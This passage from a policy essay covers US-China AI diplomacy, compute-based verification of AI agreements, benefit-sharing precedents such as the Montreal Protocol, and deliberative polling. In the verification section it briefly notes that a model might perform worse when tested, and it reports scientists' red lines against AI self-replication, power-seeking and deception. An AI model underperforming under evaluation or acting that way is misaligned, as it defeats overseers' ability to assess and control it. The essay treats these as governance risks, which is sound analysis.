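By June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union had more to destroy, and it accepted the imbalance to get rid of the Pershings. Rivals evidently don't need to make equal sacrifices if each removes what the other fears most.

The treaty held up much less well after its inspections ended in 2001, as its text had provided. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, relying on intelligence that it was reluctant to publish. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. The United States left the treaty in 2019, partly because China remained free to build the same kind of missile. This retaliation came five years after the public accusation and ended the agreement without restoring compliance.

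A total ban made the inspectors' work easier because finding a single banned missile proved a breach. Under a limit of 500 missiles, they would have had to find and count every one. The missiles were also large, came from a few factories and had no civilian use. Inspectors would have few of these advantages with AI.

### From Lima to Washington

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can check whether the other is complying, but it may not need to. A government that let a machine start a nuclear war would probably be destroyed in the retaliation, so each side has its own reason to keep the promise.

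They made this promise while other nuclear talks were stalled. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), American and Chinese officials had last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. A dispute over another subject can therefore stop talks that both sides have reason to want. AI talks face the same risk because the two countries also disagree over chip exports, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

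Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, American legislators and AI executives urged Donald Trump to seek a safety framework. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reports that Trump posted before meeting Xi that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and claimed that China did too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice. Xi said publicly that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

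Trump and Xi's agreement on AI was more modest than a safety framework. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange was to take place by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel, so the evidence that it exists doesn't come from only one side.

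Neither government explained how the channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an obvious candidate is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A channel that covered every break-in would be very different from one limited to serious harm, because an agent can break into a network without causing serious harm.

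Triolo also points out that each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents to it. The United States has no general federal law requiring this, and an attack that spreads between hospitals could do most of its damage before the reporting deadlines in California's and New York's laws. The dispute in Congress over national reporting rules therefore affects what Washington could tell Beijing.

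Even so, it is easier to check whether a rival is using an incident channel honestly than whether it is obeying a limit on AI development. A country that suffers an attack may notice it without any inspectors, and if its rival doesn't report the incident, the country learns something about how reliable the channel is. But it would not notice dangerous behaviour that stays inside the rival's laboratories. A government would also hesitate to report a failure that exposed a weakness in its own networks.

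The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described US aims for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He also said they would keep competing.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies. Their governments described the result differently.

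| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Both presidents agreed that at least minimal guardrails would be good | The two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI |
| Military decisions | Both agreed that no major operation should begin without human involvement | AI should always remain under human control, with no mention of military limits |
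| Form | Remarks in television interviews | Official written account of the talks |

The "minimum guardrails" come from Trump's description of the meeting to NBC. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ: Μιλήσαμε με τον Σι για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which credits Reuters, reports that when the interviewer asked what a minimum meant, Trump said they had not gone into definitions. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) also carries the remark. These reports confirm that Trump made the claim, but not that Xi agreed to anything specific.

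The account of the military understanding comes from Bessent, who told CNBC about it the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then speaking only of "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing its target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding.

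The Chinese account is vaguer but more formal. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, cites the official news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi called for stronger communication on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry said Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the ministry described no particular safety mechanism. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

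China may have left out the military understanding because Bessent overstated it, or because China preferred not to commit its army in public. A joint text would settle what the two governments agreed to. Until there is one, the safest conclusion is that both support human control in principle and that the United States claims a more specific understanding.

*O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, points out that the new understanding would go further than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. The article also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. The answer matters because armies can act faster if they leave people out. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it act faster than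 its opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person who has four seconds to approve a target is technically involved but can hardly exercise any judgement. Each side would therefore have a real temptation to cheat on the new understanding, unlike the nuclear promise.

At the same summit, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. He also said that the technology had some bad elements and that people had to be careful with it. These positions are compatible if he wants a private understanding with one rival but no rules that other countries help to write. The United States has acted the same way at the UN. This leaves open whether two governments could manage the danger by themselves.

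Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met as a group in Shenzhen and repeated the Reagan-Gorbachev sentence about nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. The sentence is a poor guide to what will happen next. A treaty followed its use in 1985, but the Arms Control Association notes that five nuclear powers also affirmed it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

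Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). As of early December, the summit had not yet taken place, so it had produced no result on AI.

### What inspectors would have to see

The Shenzhen understanding has no inspection system. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, since an army could show inspectors a drone that waits for human approval, then change its software the next day. Mission records might reveal the change, but they would also reveal military secrets.

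An agreement to limit the training of large models would be easier to check, because training leaves physical traces. California's law on advanced models applies to those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and in practice might manage 40 per cent of that during training. At that rate, reaching the threshold in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. With their servers and cooling, they would use around 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes.

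A building that uses this much power is hard to hide from satellites, but satellites can't show what its chips are doing. The same data centre might be training a forbidden model, answering questions from millions of users or forecasting the weather. Inspectors would need to establish:

- how many advanced chips the country has, and where they are
- which of them are connected closely enough to train one model together
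- whether the work they do matches what their owner has declared
- what the finished model can do, if the agreement limits capabilities as well as computing power

Counting the chips is the most familiar of these tasks. A handful of companies make the most advanced ones, so factory records could show how many exist. But the count would have to be very accurate. In a country with a million H100s, an inventory that was 97 per cent complete would miss 30,000, which could be enough for the run described above. Chips sold before the agreement would be the hardest to find, especially those already smuggled.

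A developer could also divide the work among ten sites, each with 2,900 chips and using about 4 megawatts, which would look like ordinary data centres. Training across distant sites is slower and more complicated, although engineers are getting better at it. If better training methods halved the necessary computing power every year, the same model would need only about 3,600 chips after three years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection.

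### Proposals for verification

Verification proposals published in 2025 and 2026 generally combine several imperfect checks, so that a government would have to defeat all of them to cheat. If three independent checks each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a breach, together they would have about a 66 per cent chance. In practice, the checks would not be fully independent, because a government that hid a whole data centre would escape most of them at once.

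The simplest proposals rely on chip registers, visits to large data centres, electricity records, satellite images and protection for employees who report violations. Governments could start most of these measures with existing technology. The main obstacle is that each side would have to let the other's inspectors, or neutral ones, into some of its most valuable buildings.

More ambitious proposals would put monitoring devices on the chips or on the cables between them. A device might confirm a chip's location, or record a sample of its work in a form that nobody could alter. Inspectors could then repeat part of that work on a computer both sides trusted and check the result against the owner's declaration. If done well, this would let them confirm that a company was serving customers rather than training a new model, without seeing the customers' data or copying the model.

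These methods are not yet ready for use between rival powers. A device that stops an ordinary company from cheating might not withstand a government that owned the chip and could spend months taking it apart. China would also suspect American monitoring hardware of spying or hiding an off switch, and the United States would suspect the same of Chinese hardware. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a system that both would accept. Repeating a calculation exactly is also difficult, because large groups of chips can give slightly different results each time.

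Even perfect monitoring of training would leave gaps. Developers now improve models considerably after the main training run, and they can get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each question. A spy could also steal a trained model, which requires little more than storage space. Testing models' abilities would help with some of these gaps, but a developer might give inspectors a weaker version, or the model might perform worse when it appeared to be being tested.

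A first agreement would work better if it covered what governments can already observe. They could notify each other before very large training runs, much as nuclear powers have notified each other of missile launches, and exchange figures on their biggest data centres. Either government could still make false declarations, but the other could check them against power use, chip sales and its own intelligence. This would give both governments practice in checking each other's claims before either had to rely on those checks, though it would not enforce a pause on superintelligence.

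### What the scientists have produced

Chinese and Western scientists have reached more detailed agreements on AI safety than their governments have. Their best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists based in North America, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists.

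In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on "red lines" for AI. They said AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive the people who made them. In Venice six months later, the scientists called for national safety authorities that would register advanced models and respond to emergencies, an international body to coordinate those authorities, and research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deployment, and asked governments to agree on red lines that others could verify.

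These statements are not binding. The organisers also invited people who already took the dangers seriously, so agreement among them is weak evidence of what generals or trade officials would accept. A Chinese professor may be able to explain Beijing's concerns but can't promise that the army will share its records.

The meetings are more useful for working out the details that leaders skip. Since 2019, experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have met to discuss military AI and compare what each side means by the same terms. They were discussing limits on AI in nuclear command before Biden and Xi made their 2024 promise, although outsiders can't tell how much the talks influenced it. Negotiators who wanted to turn Bessent's interview into a rule would need to define a "major" operation and decide how much time a person must have to refuse one. Scientists and retired officers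 could draft answers before either government had to defend them in public.

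## Can sharing the benefits of AI win agreement?

Benefit-sharing means giving other countries access to AI, a share of the income from it or the means to use it, sometimes in return for accepting rules. It might give a country a reason to accept a rule that would otherwise leave it worse off. Inspections can't do that, though they can show whether the country is keeping the rule.

### How a transfer works

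Suppose a safety rule would benefit a rich country by 10 points and harm a poorer one by 2 through delays, salary costs and lost business.

| | Rich country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 |
| Rule without payment | 10 | −2 |
| Rule with a payment of 5 | 5 | 3 |

The poorer country rejects the rule without a payment, but any payment between 2 and 10 makes both countries better off than no rule. That leaves a wide range to bargain over, unlike the 80 cents in the earlier game with rich and poor players. If the rule cost the poorer country more than 10, no payment would satisfy both. The poorer country has a reason to exaggerate its costs, since the richer one may not be able to tell a cost of 2 from a cost of 4.

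A transfer can fail because either country may break the deal. If the poorer country complies first, the rich one can refuse to pay and keep its 5 points. If the rich country pays first, the poorer one may take the payment and ignore the rule, ending up with 5 points instead of 3.

Paying in instalments reduces both problems. Spread over ten years, the rich country's gain from the rule is 1 point a year, the poorer country's loss is 0.2, and the payment is 0.5. Suppose the deal ends permanently if either side breaks it. By cheating, the poorer country saves 0.2 now but loses 0.3 in every later year. By refusing to pay, the rich country saves 0.5 now but loses 0.5 in every later year. Neither gains from a breach if it expects the deal to last at least two more years. This works only if each side can notice a breach and the payer can stop providing the benefit. A government can do that with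 money, but not with an AI model that somebody has copied.

Sharing the benefit can also spread the danger that the rule was meant to reduce. If the 5 points come as technology that creates a new risk, and that risk lowers the rich country's payoff by 6, the rich country ends up at −1, worse off than with no deal.

### How the Montreal Protocol paid for agreement

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most of the world's refrigerators, but they damaged the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC use. Rich countries had caused most of the damage, but China and India were about to supply refrigerators to hundreds of millions of households. Both joined only after members agreed in 1990 to help pay for alternatives.

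Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main substances per person each year also got ten years longer than rich countries to comply, provided they stayed below that level in the meantime. Members have kept this approach for newer chemicals such as hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Most developing countries had to stop increasing their HFC use in 2024, and a smaller group has until 2028.

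The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' "incremental costs", the extra expense of complying. If new factory equipment would normally cost $10 million and the ozone-safe version costs $12 million, the Fund would pay the $2 million difference. Outsiders can check the price of equipment, which makes it harder for a country to exaggerate its costs.

Article 5 also protects recipients if donors don't deliver. A developing country that can't comply because the promised money or technology hasn't arrived can notify the Secretariat. The other members then can't begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case. This doesn't force donors to pay, but those who don't may not get the compliance they wanted. *The Future of the Montreal Protocol* (Duval, 1999) discusses how far contributions are legally binding.

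Countries that stayed outside the treaty faced trade restrictions. As the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* sets out, members had to stop importing the main substances from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to discourage exports of the technology for making these substances. A non-member could avoid the trade bans by meeting the same limits and supplying data to prove it. According to Brack, negotiators later disagreed about whether the main aim had been to persuade countries to join or to stop companies from moving production to non-members.

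### The double majority

Donors and recipients control the Fund jointly, with seven members each on its Executive Committee. The committee tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, the rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI* require a double majority, which means a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group. The Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* describes this voting rule as a way to keep either group from dominating.

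| Votes in favour | Two-thirds overall? | Majority in each group? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 donors, 3 recipients | Yes | No | Fails |
| 6 donors, 4 recipients | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| 5 donors, 5 recipients | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| 4 donors, 5 recipients | No | Yes | Fails |

With all 14 members voting, four from either group can block a decision. Under the two-thirds rule alone, donors would need the votes of three recipients, and the double majority raises that number only to four. The equal division of seats matters more, because recipients would have almost no seats if seats depended on contributions, and donors would be heavily outnumbered if every country had a vote.

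Members have relied on consensus in practice. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes that a vote on committee membership that month would have been the first under the Protocol. The voting rules may still have influenced earlier negotiations, since each side knew it could not outvote the other.

### What the money achieved

Donors pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund between 1991 and the end of 2025, and the Fund paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. By June 2026, the Fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries and completed 86 per cent of them. The projects close or convert factories, train technicians and teach customs officers to recognise illegal shipments.

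The treaty has eliminated 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances worldwide, and the ozone layer is recovering, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Many of these substances also trap heat, and IISD cites an estimate that the original controls will prevent up to 1°C of warming by 2050. The payments were not the only cause of this progress, since companies also developed substitutes, but without the payments China and India might have stayed outside the treaty for much longer.

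Transfers can still fail in the same three ways under this system. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Only $360 million of the $695 million is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier contributions, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. The treaty's expert panel had estimated a need for $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). However, the donors are not clearly in default. The United States and Australia argued that the last round had provided far more than recipients needed, and the large sum left over gives that argument some support.

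Some countries have also broken the limits. In the 2010s, scientists detected an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned substance, and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the findings became public. In November 2025, members for the first time suspended a country's right to trade a group of controlled substances with other members, barring North Korea from trading hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) with them. Members also want to know why measurements of another gas, HFC-23, don't match the emissions countries report.

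Some of the replacements, called HFCs, don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Their use grew because countries were phasing out older chemicals. In 2016, members adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs too.

### Why ozone was easier than AI

Countries could give up CFCs without giving up refrigeration, because refrigerators can use other gases. A highly capable AI model has no such substitute, because the same skill in biology could help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. Also, no government expected CFCs to give it a military advantage.

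Compliance was also easier to check, because there were few chemicals and anyone with the right instruments could measure them in the air. The cost of converting a factory is easier to establish than the growth a country might lose by giving up an AI system that doesn't yet exist.

The Fund's payments were also small. At the rate projected for 2026, the five American companies mentioned earlier would spend as much on infrastructure in less than two days as the Fund paid out in 35 years. Rich countries and their companies could therefore afford a similar fund for AI, but its payments would be tiny compared with what the industry hopes to earn.

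### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, offered countries a technology closely related to the one it restricted. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear energy and promised them help in developing it. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

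In 1963, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. Help with civilian nuclear technology can explain only part of this, because many countries also had American or Soviet protection, and some decided that nuclear weapons would make them less safe.

All three kinds of failure have occurred in the nuclear bargain. Many countries without nuclear weapons think the nuclear powers have broken their promise to disarm, since they still have about 12,000 warheads. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

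India's 1974 nuclear test showed that civilian help could spread nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. It never joined the NPT, but it had promised its suppliers to use the reactor peacefully. Researchers disagree about how often such help leads to weapons. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving more civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller concluded in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes had rarely gone on to build weapons.

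Some forms of help are safer than others. A country that enriches its own uranium for power stations could use the same kind of centrifuges to make bomb material, while one that buys finished fuel can't do so as easily. The IAEA therefore keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members to buy if their usual supply fails. Similarly, a country could use an advanced AI model on a supplier's computers without receiving a copy that it could alter, but it would have to trust the supplier not to cut it off.

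### Samples in return for vaccines

The Pandemic Agreement, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in May 2025, depends on another exchange. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and companies that used them would share the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The agreement aims for participating manufacturers to give WHO access to 20 per cent of their pandemic production, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices.

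Governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). They can't sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement until the annex is finished, and they missed their original deadline of May 2026. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators then asked for up to another year. Their latest round ended on 13 November without a finished annex, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gives a new target of May 2027.

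The exchange is difficult because the two sides can't deliver at the same time. A laboratory in Kinshasa can send a genetic sequence around the world in seconds, but a vaccine takes months. By then, the country that shared the sequence has nothing left to withhold. Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories in 2007 for this reason, arguing that companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011, WHO members agreed on a separate system for pandemic influenza, in which manufacturers sign contracts promising vaccines, money or other help.

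The same concern has held up the annex. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want to let researchers and companies use genetic sequences anonymously. WHO would then struggle to find out who had used a sequence, let alone hold them to a promise. Developing countries want enforceable contracts. Drug companies and scientists may reasonably fear that registration and contracts would delay research in an emergency, when a delay of a few weeks could lead to many deaths.

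Negotiators also disagree about what the system should cover. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes talks in September on the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential", the role of laboratories and databases, and supervision of the system. Delegates reported progress but no consensus.

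An AI agreement could have the same problem with timing. If poorer countries agreed not to host certain training runs in return for access to the resulting models, they would give up business now for a service that might arrive years later. A contract that set the price, the amount of access and the compensation for late delivery would be worth more to them than a promise to share benefits "equitably".

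### Computing power and a fund

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to build and use AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing income. It also lists reasons a government might share, such as reducing poverty, giving other countries more control over their technology, and winning support for international rules. One scheme may not serve all these aims, because the countries that most need a grant to reduce poverty may not be the ones whose compliance matters most.

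In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI proposed a global fund to help poorer countries with computing power, data and skills. Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion in February 2026. Contributions from governments and companies would be voluntary. The fund is mainly a form of aid and doesn't require recipients to accept particular safety rules. It could build goodwill and help countries carry out rules they already support, but it would be less useful for persuading a reluctant government.

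Some of the money could pay for shared computing power. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing facilities with a duty to serve developing countries, partly funded by donors and development banks. Independent reviewers would help decide who could use them, and public-interest projects would have priority. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares a larger version, a "CERN for AI", to the European physics laboratory, whose members share equipment that few of them could afford alone.

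How the computing power is divided affects both its usefulness and its danger. At a rough cost of $50,000 per advanced chip, including its share of the building, $3 billion would buy 60,000 chips. In one place, they could complete the training run described earlier, which needed 29,000 chips for 100 days. If they were divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, each country would get about 450. A health ministry could use 450 chips to adapt an existing model to local languages, for example, but would need more than 17 years to complete that training run. A shared centre would therefore need strict rules about large projects, while smaller centres could be less restrictive.

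### Access to advanced models

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) comes closest to copying the Montreal Protocol. It suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could attract countries that don't lead in AI. Members would also have to restrict trade in AI products with countries not certified as meeting the rules. The paper cites the GovAI report's suggestion that sharing may appeal to leading countries too, because it could increase their share of the world market. A leading country that gains customers by sharing has less reason to break its promise to share, although those customers may become more dependent on it.

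An earlier proposal, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or buy advanced systems and distribute them. Governments could gain access by accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. The paper presents this exchange as more speculative than using the Collaborative to help people the market neglects.

Conditional access works only if members get something they can't easily find elsewhere. Suppose a government values access to the best model at 10 points and an open model, which anyone can download for free, at 8, and that following the safety rules would take away 3 points. It would get 7 points by joining and 8 by using the open model, so it would not join. It would join if the open model were worth only 5. This incentive weakens as open models become more capable. Trade restrictions could restore some of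 it, but they would also hurt poorer countries that had rejected the rules because they couldn't afford to carry them out.

Suppliers must also be able to withdraw access from a country that breaks the rules, but not for any other reason. After the US order against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, foreign governments would have good reason to doubt a promise from one company or one government. An agreement could require a committee of suppliers and users to decide on any withdrawal, with a period of notice unless there was an immediate danger. Countries could also arrange a second supplier. These protections would make the offer more credible, but a government that believed its security was at risk might ignore them.

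### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large future profits. The promise costs little while such profits are unlikely, so companies may be more willing to make it now than later. As an illustration, the paper suggests basing a company's payments on its annual profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The dollar figures below assume a gross world product of $120 trillion.

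| Part of annual profits | Share given away |
|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with profits of $150 billion would pay $300 million. One with profits of $2 trillion would pay about $171 billion, more than 40 times what the Multilateral Fund has paid out since 1991. The clause would therefore raise little money unless AI transformed the economy. None of the leading AI companies appears to have adopted it.

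The clause's main weakness is that the company would have the strongest reason to default just when the payment mattered most. O'Keefe and colleagues intend the clause to be legally binding, but a company with $2 trillion in annual profits could afford to fight it in court or lobby its government to block the payments. The government might also want to tax the same profits for its own citizens. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that countries other than the one where a company has its headquarters also have a fair claim to the profits, because their workers, users, data and supply chains may contribute to them. It lists royalties, international funds and taxes where income arises as possible ways to share the profits.

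A similar promise between rival countries could make racing less attractive. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a developer that raced alone got 4 points, while the one that held back got 0. If each side had to give the other 40 per cent of its gains, the payoffs would be:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1.6, 2.4 |
| **A races** | 2.4, 1.6 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by holding back if it's more than 40 per cent sure that the other will too. If the shared portion of the benefits rose above 50 per cent, holding back would be better whatever the other side did. However, a country could share income more easily than military power, and after winning the race it might be strong enough to refuse to pay. Rivals would need to start sharing before either had a decisive lead, perhaps by owning part of each other's companies.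 The United States and China are unlikely to accept that while they restrict each other's investment and technology.

### Promises and deliveries

Climate funds show how far contributions can fall short of what recipients need. *COP31's Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that several rich countries, including the United States, Britain and France, made no new commitments to the Adaptation Fund in November 2026. A separate fund for damage from climate change reports receiving 176 requests from 119 countries (FRLD, 2026).

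| Fund | Target or amount requested | Money pledged or available | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation Fund, November 2026 | At least $300 million a year | $50.2 million | About 17% |
| Loss and damage fund, July 2026 | About $2.8 billion | $342 million | About 12% |

Requests are not a reliable measure of need, because governments ask for more when they expect to receive only part of what they request. But these figures suggest that a voluntary AI fund could easily fall well short of its target, even if most governments supported its purpose.

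China has made some of the most specific offers of help with AI. In July 2026, it promised to provide 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, and to help 30 more countries use Mazu, its AI-based weather warning system. More than 40 national weather agencies already use Mazu, according to an opinion column in the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper. The column strongly favours China's policy, and it is too early to judge whether China will keep its pledges.

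Five thousand training places over five years is 1,000 a year. Split evenly, that would be about 34 a year for each of the 29 countries that founded the new AI organisation in Shanghai, or seven for each member of the Group of 77. Seven trained officials could greatly help a small country's AI regulator, but they wouldn't relieve a shortage of electricity or computing power. Early flood warnings may help more people, and sooner, than training does. Sam Daws, an adviser at the University of Oxford, told Global Times that such help works best when providers coordinate it, follow each government's priorities and adapt it to local languages and conditions.

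The pledges, as reported, don't require recipients to accept safety rules, so they are closer to aid or diplomacy than to the exchange in the Montreal Protocol. They could still win China support at the UN. A country that gives aid directly can choose its partners and take the credit, which makes such aid attractive to donors but less dependable for recipients. The Multilateral Fund allows for both motives by letting donors spend up to 20 per cent of their contributions on projects with countries they choose.

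### An offer that countries might accept

Benefit-sharing is most likely to win agreement where a rule has a cost that outsiders can measure and the payment creates little danger. Paying poorer countries to test imported AI systems, investigate accidents and keep records of large data centres would meet both conditions. Offices for this work in 100 countries, at $3 million a year each, would cost $300 million a year, slightly less than the Multilateral Fund's average annual budget for 2024–2026. Donors could release each year's money once an office had published its results, and recipients could have later deadlines if the money didn't arrive.

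A committee like the Multilateral Fund's could manage the payments, but its members would first have to decide which group China belonged to. China sits with the developing countries in the Multilateral Fund, but in an AI fund it would be one of the few countries able to supply chips, models and money. If it sat with the United States among seven suppliers, neither could block a decision alone, because blocking would take four votes. If it sat with the recipients, it might lead a group that depended on its technology, and the double majority rule could turn disputes between China and the United States into disputes between rich and poor countries.

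Such a fund could give poorer countries a reason to report accidents or refuse smuggled chips. It would do much less to persuade the United States and China to limit their own most advanced systems, since neither needs the other's money and each values a possible lead far more than anything a fund could pay.

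## Can public deliberation find common ground between opposed groups?

A fund can pay a government to accept a costly rule, but money doesn't settle a disagreement between citizens about whether the rule is right. People have tried two main ways of finding out what opposed groups would both accept: deliberative assemblies and bridging methods. A deliberative assembly is a group chosen by lot to reflect a population, which studies an issue, discusses it and gives a judgement. A bridging method ranks or drafts statements by how much support they win from people who usually disagree.

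### From the lottery to the final judgement

Organisers of an assembly invite people at random, then choose among those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and other respects. They write briefing papers with arguments for and against each option, ideally checked by advisers who disagree with each other. Participants talk in small groups with a neutral moderator, agree on questions for a panel of experts, and then give their judgement.

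A citizens' assembly makes a joint recommendation. British Columbia's had about 160 members, who met on successive weekends. In a deliberative poll, participants fill in the same confidential questionnaire before and after the event and make no group decision. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that this frees people from pressure to go along with the crowd. A joint recommendation is easier for a government to act on, but a questionnaire better shows what each person thinks.

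Discussion seems to change opinions more than briefing papers do. In earlier deliberative polls, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas for America in One Room, an event held over a long weekend. Participants stayed in the same groups of about 13 throughout. A control group of 844 people answered the same questionnaires but did not attend.

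Participants used a 0-to-10 scale to rate 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The researchers classed 26 as extremely polarised, because many Republicans and Democrats started at opposite ends of the scale and most others in each party leaned towards their party's end. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. The researchers counted 19 of these changes as statistically significant, including one where the gap didn't shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour.

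| Proposal | Republicans in favour, before and after | Democrats in favour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Keep protecting immigrants brought to the US illegally as children | 36%, 61% | 89%, 95% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 23%, 62% | 66%, 88% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 15%, 5% | 62%, 21% |

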